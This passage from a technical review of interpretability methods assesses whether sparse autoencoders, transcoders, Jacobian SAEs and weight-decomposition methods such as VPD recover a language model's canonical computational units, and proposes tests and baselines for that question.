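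A study of networks that solve physics equations appears to show that a latent's causal role can be stable even when its direction is not. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) trained small networks on six equations, including those for heat flow and shock waves. Each network takes a position and a time and returns the solution's value there. Patil and colleagues then trained SAEs with 512 latents on the 128-neuron last hidden layer.

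For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, Patil and colleagues found the latent whose activity correlated with it best. They subtracted that latent's contribution and measured how widely the effect spread, using the smallest share of positions and times that contained 80 percent of the change in the output. This share averaged 0.32 for SAE latents and 0.59 for principal components, so the SAE's effects were more localised. But when latents from SAEs with different seeds were matched one-to-one, their mean cosine similarity was only 0.35, and 1.5 percent of pairs were above 0.7. They conclude that the localisation is a property of the network, not of any particular dictionary.

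The derivation above undermines this conclusion, because only a linear step separates the SAE's layer from the output. If z is the latent's activation at some position and time, d its direction and w the output weights, the change in the output is

z(w · d)

The product w · d is the same everywhere, so it affects the size of the change but not how widely it spreads. Any other direction with a nonzero product would give the same localisation score. The test therefore measures where the latent is active. An SAE latent that is zero over most of the grid automatically has a localised effect, while a principal component is rarely zero.

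The evidence for stability is also indirect. The 0.35 figure comes from comparing SAEs trained with different seeds on the same network, but the claim that localisation is stable is based on comparing networks trained with different seeds. Patil and colleagues would have to measure localisation across SAE seeds to support the conclusion. They say that the standard deviation of localisation across networks is below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the spreads in their results table range from 0.11 to 0.33, perhaps because those also cover different physical quantities.

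Their control has a further problem. They compared the chosen latents with ten others of similar average activation, using a formula in which a negative score means the chosen latent's effect is more localised. The average score was slightly negative for two equations and positive for four, but they interpret the positive scores as successes. If the formula is right, the control latents had more localised effects on average for those four equations.

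The experiment would be more informative at an earlier hidden layer, because the change would then pass through more nonlinear steps before reaching the output. Its shape in the output could therefore depend on the latent's direction as well as on where the latent is active.

### Training dictionaries on the network's output

An ordinary SAE learns latents that reduce reconstruction error, even if later layers don't use them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) changed this objective in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They replace the activations at one layer with the output of an end-to-end SAE, which they train to make the network's predictions match the original ones as closely as possible, with an L1 penalty on the code. In a second version, they also train the SAE to match the original activations at later layers.

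They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that did similar damage to the network's predictions.

| What training tries to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAEs needed at most about half as many active latents, so much of what an ordinary SAE encodes has little effect on the network's predictions. The ordinary SAE's directions were also more tightly clustered, as expected if it split features more finely than those predictions require.

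But Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained only on the output learned quite different directions with different seeds, while both of the other kinds were consistent. The output-only SAEs also produced activations at later layers that were very different from the original ones, so the network was reaching similar final predictions through different intermediate computations.

If later layers ignore some direction n, then a dictionary direction d and the direction d + cn have the same effect on the output for any number c. Reconstruction error would distinguish them. Matching the output instead of reconstructing the activations therefore removes directions that don't affect the output, but it also removes a constraint on the directions that do.

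Matching later activations restores some of that constraint. The resulting directions resembled those of the ordinary SAE more closely, although the similarities fell into two groups, one high and one low. The high similarities aren't independent evidence that the network uses those directions, because each layer in GPT-2 adds its output to the residual stream, so later activations still contain the vector the ordinary SAE was reconstructing.

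Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar problem with transcoders, which replace a layer instead of a vector. A transcoder predicts a feedforward layer's output from its input, using a few active latents. The team trained transcoders for all four feedforward layers of a small language model to match the model's final output. The best set trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by only 0.18 when given those activations. When transcoders trained this way received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on activations with those errors also did badly when given the original activations.

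These transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another. If each had learned what its layer does, the source of its input would have made little difference. They also agreed less across seeds. The average cosine between a latent's direction and its closest counterpart from another seed was 0.44, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained to reproduce each layer separately. A good match to the network's output is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own units.

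### How sharply the output responds

Another test is to add a small vector along one direction to the activations and measure how much the predictions change. According to Braun and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* found that predictions were more sensitive to changes along SAE directions than to changes along other directions, such as principal components.

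Sensitivity to small changes is a poor guide to units, however. For a small step of size ε in a direction v of length 1, the change in the predicted probabilities (their KL divergence) is approximately

½ε²vᵀFv

where F is a matrix that depends on the input. Suppose later layers read cats and cars by taking dot products with a and b, which have a cosine of 0.6, and the output is equally sensitive to both readings, so that F = aaᵀ + bbᵀ. The value of vᵀFv is then 1.36 for the cat direction and 1.6 for a direction halfway between cat and car. The mixture has the larger effect because it changes both readings at once. This is the same mixture that PCA returned in the earlier example.

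The result also depends on how the random directions are chosen. A direction chosen uniformly in a 768-dimensional space is spread over all the principal components, including many along which activations hardly vary and which later layers may ignore. Most SAE directions would probably affect the output more than that. The difference between the activation vectors of two random tokens, scaled to the same length, would be a harder comparison. Random mixtures of the SAE's own directions would be harder still. If the mixtures affected the output as much as the individual directions, the SAE would have found a region that matters but not the units within it.

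Units should become visible when steps are large enough to cross thresholds. If two latents are separate units for the next layer, the interaction between them should be close to zero for most neurons, and rotating the pair should increase it. An experimenter could measure this interaction for many pairs of latents that are often active together, and compare them with rotated pairs in the same planes. The steps should stay within the range of strengths that occur in real text, because a network's response to impossible activations is weak evidence of what it normally does.

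A network's response to movement in a direction does not by itself show that the direction is a canonical feature, because the network can respond systematically even when the direction is only a small part of a larger unit. The smooth changes along the temperature curve in the earlier Llama experiment are an example.

### Making the links between layers sparser

If the right units make a network's computation simpler, a researcher can search for dictionaries with that property. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes training two TopK SAEs together, one on the input of a feedforward layer and one on its output. Besides reconstruction, the training rewards sparse links between the two sets of latents. It measures the links with the Jacobian, a table of derivatives

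Jᵢⱼ = ∂z′ᵢ / ∂zⱼ

which gives the effect of a small change in input latent j on output latent i. With k latents active on each side, at most k² entries can be nonzero, and the training pushes most of these towards zero.

This takes account of the layer's nonlinearity, which an ordinary SAE does not model. But counting the links used for each input can favour compounds, just as counting active latents can. Suppose a layer passes on an object's colour and shape unchanged. A blue square uses two links (blue to blue and square to square) if each side has six separate entries for colours and shapes, but only one if each side has nine compound entries.

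Counting the links in the whole dictionary favours the separate entries instead, because they need six links in total and the compounds need nine. A search for units should therefore count distinct links across the whole dataset as well as links per input. The total would also penalise a dictionary that has a separate latent, with one link, for every input.

Links that are sparse because training rewarded sparsity are not evidence about the network. Researchers should run the same method on a network with random weights and compare the sparsity at equal reconstruction accuracy. A more independent test would be to train the two SAEs without rewarding sparse links and check whether their links are sparser than those between rotated or randomly mixed versions of the same dictionaries.

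The Jacobian also misses some effects because it measures only responses to very small changes. For example, it is zero for a ReLU neuron just below its threshold, although a slightly larger change would activate the neuron.

### Decomposing the weights

Looking for units in the weights is more direct, because the weights determine what the network does with its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that activation-based methods do not yet provide a canonical way to factor a model, and that the weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms if training encodes them there.

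*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the activation vector with v and multiplies u by the result. There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, and all give the same Wx, so the linear-reading problem arises again. The method selects among them by their effect on the final output, after all the later nonlinear steps, and searches for a split in which each input requires as few subcomponents as possible.

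Bushnaq and colleagues developed this into a method called VPD. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then weaken or remove the unimportant subcomponents in many combinations, and train the decomposition to keep the output the same. They choose some combinations at random and others by searching for those that change the output most.

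The requirement that any combination of unimportant subcomponents be removable is meant to exclude lookup tables. Without it, a decomposition could have a special subcomponent for every text, with all the others treated as unimportant, and reproduce every output without explaining anything. Such a decomposition fails the requirement because leaving some of the other subcomponents switched on adds their contributions and spoils the output. The requirement also means that two subcomponents that cancel each other count as important if removing only one of them changes the result.

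*What VPD found*

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were important for each token. Many had clear roles. For example, one pair in an attention layer directs attention to recent tokens across several attention heads. Removing the first member of the pair greatly reduced that attention, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect.

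The decomposition is far from exact. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 when only the important subcomponents were active, and the original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training. Removing some combinations of the unimportant subcomponents also changed the output. In a search for harmful combinations, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can exploit the faint interference between features in superposition, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

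The results on dictionary size are the most encouraging for a canonical list. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens in every case. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their available latents. If there were one absolute list, we would expect the number of units to stay fixed, but no SAE experiment described so far has found this.

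But even if the number of subcomponents is fixed, the subcomponents themselves may differ, just as a plane always has two axes but their directions are arbitrary. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed the seed, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its closest counterpart was 0.48 for the writing directions u and 0.52 for the reading directions v. Both averages were about 0.13 before training, so the runs have some structure in common, but they match much less closely than the transcoders trained layer by layer.

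For whole subcomponents, the average was only 0.28. This sounds worse than it is, because the cosine between two such matrices is the product of the cosines between their parts:

cos(uvᵀ, u′v′ᵀ) = cos(u, u′) × cos(v, v′)

If two parts each have a cosine of 0.5, the product of their cosines is 0.25. A pair that just passes the usual threshold of 0.7 on both parts would score 0.49 as a whole.

The low agreement also weakens their evidence against splitting. At a cosine threshold of 0.5, only 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 percent for transcoders. But few subcomponents can have more than one match if most have none. The steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence that VPD does not split its units.

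The subcomponents may not be atomic either. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some took part in two unrelated computations, one when the dot product with v was positive and the other when it was negative. To discourage such combinations, they added a penalty on how often each subcomponent is important, but they are not confident that this penalty is the best choice.

They are also unsure whether a single correct decomposition exists. Networks may learn easily because many different solutions work, and there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all equally faithful to the network. If so, the network's weights would have no canonical decomposition. But the low agreement between seeds could also come from imperfect training, as it can with SAEs. VPD's predecessors recovered known mechanisms in toy models, so a useful next step would be to measure how well VPD runs with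 different seeds agree on a larger toy model whose mechanisms are known to be unique.

*Whether the units interact simply*

Bushnaq and colleagues also roughly measured how strongly subcomponents interact. Two subcomponents scored highly if they wrote to the same neurons and were important on the same tokens. Most pairs scored far lower than a subcomponent paired with itself. The exceptions were mainly pairs within related groups and pairs that included one of the few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything.

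If a network contains separate mechanisms, there is reason to expect this pattern, because training should keep them from disturbing each other much at the neurons they share. For example, a circuit that recalls where the Eiffel Tower is and one that adds months would give wrong answers if they disturbed each other there. But the score doesn't measure whether an interaction changes the output. Subcomponents that are rarely important on the same token will also score low whatever their directions, so a random decomposition with the same frequencies of use would provide a baseline.

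### What would count as agreement

The best evidence that a network uses its sparse directions would be a match between directions found from the activations alone and units found independently from the computation alone. End-to-end SAEs don't provide this evidence because their training uses both the activations and the computation. Jacobian SAEs don't either, because their dictionaries and links are fitted together.

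A researcher could run the test on the output of a feedforward layer by training an ordinary SAE on that output and decomposing the matrix that produces it into subcomponents. The SAE's directions and the subcomponents' writing directions u are in the same space, so the researcher can match them one to one by cosine similarity. Each matched latent should also be active on the tokens for which its subcomponent is important.

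We shouldn't expect the reading directions v to coincide with the directions in the SAE's dictionary. Suppose the cat and car directions have a cosine of 0.6. A neuron that responds to cats and ignores cars must read in a direction perpendicular to car, which has a cosine of at most 0.8 with the cat direction, even if the neuron picks out cats perfectly. Comparing the reading directions with the rows of the SAE's encoder would be fairer.

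VPD's writing directions should match an SAE much more closely than a random split of the same weight matrix does, and the match should hold across several seeds of each method. These directions currently agree so poorly across VPD runs that a weak match with an SAE would be hard to interpret. A researcher could start with the subcomponents that reappear in most runs and test whether they correspond to stable SAE latents more often than chance.

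A failed test would also be informative. If both methods gave reproducible results but disagreed, the activations would have a regular structure, but its units would not be the ones the network computes with. If the methods found the same small subspaces but different directions inside them, that would favour multi-dimensional units. If only one method gave reproducible results, the comparison would mostly reveal a weakness in the other.

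The two methods could still agree just because they learn from similar text. If blue objects are nearly always square, a decomposition may treat the weights for blue and square as one mechanism because the network uses both on the same inputs, just as an SAE may learn a "blue square" latent. To rule this out, the researcher would have to repeat both searches on text that combines the properties differently, as in the earlier test for compounds.
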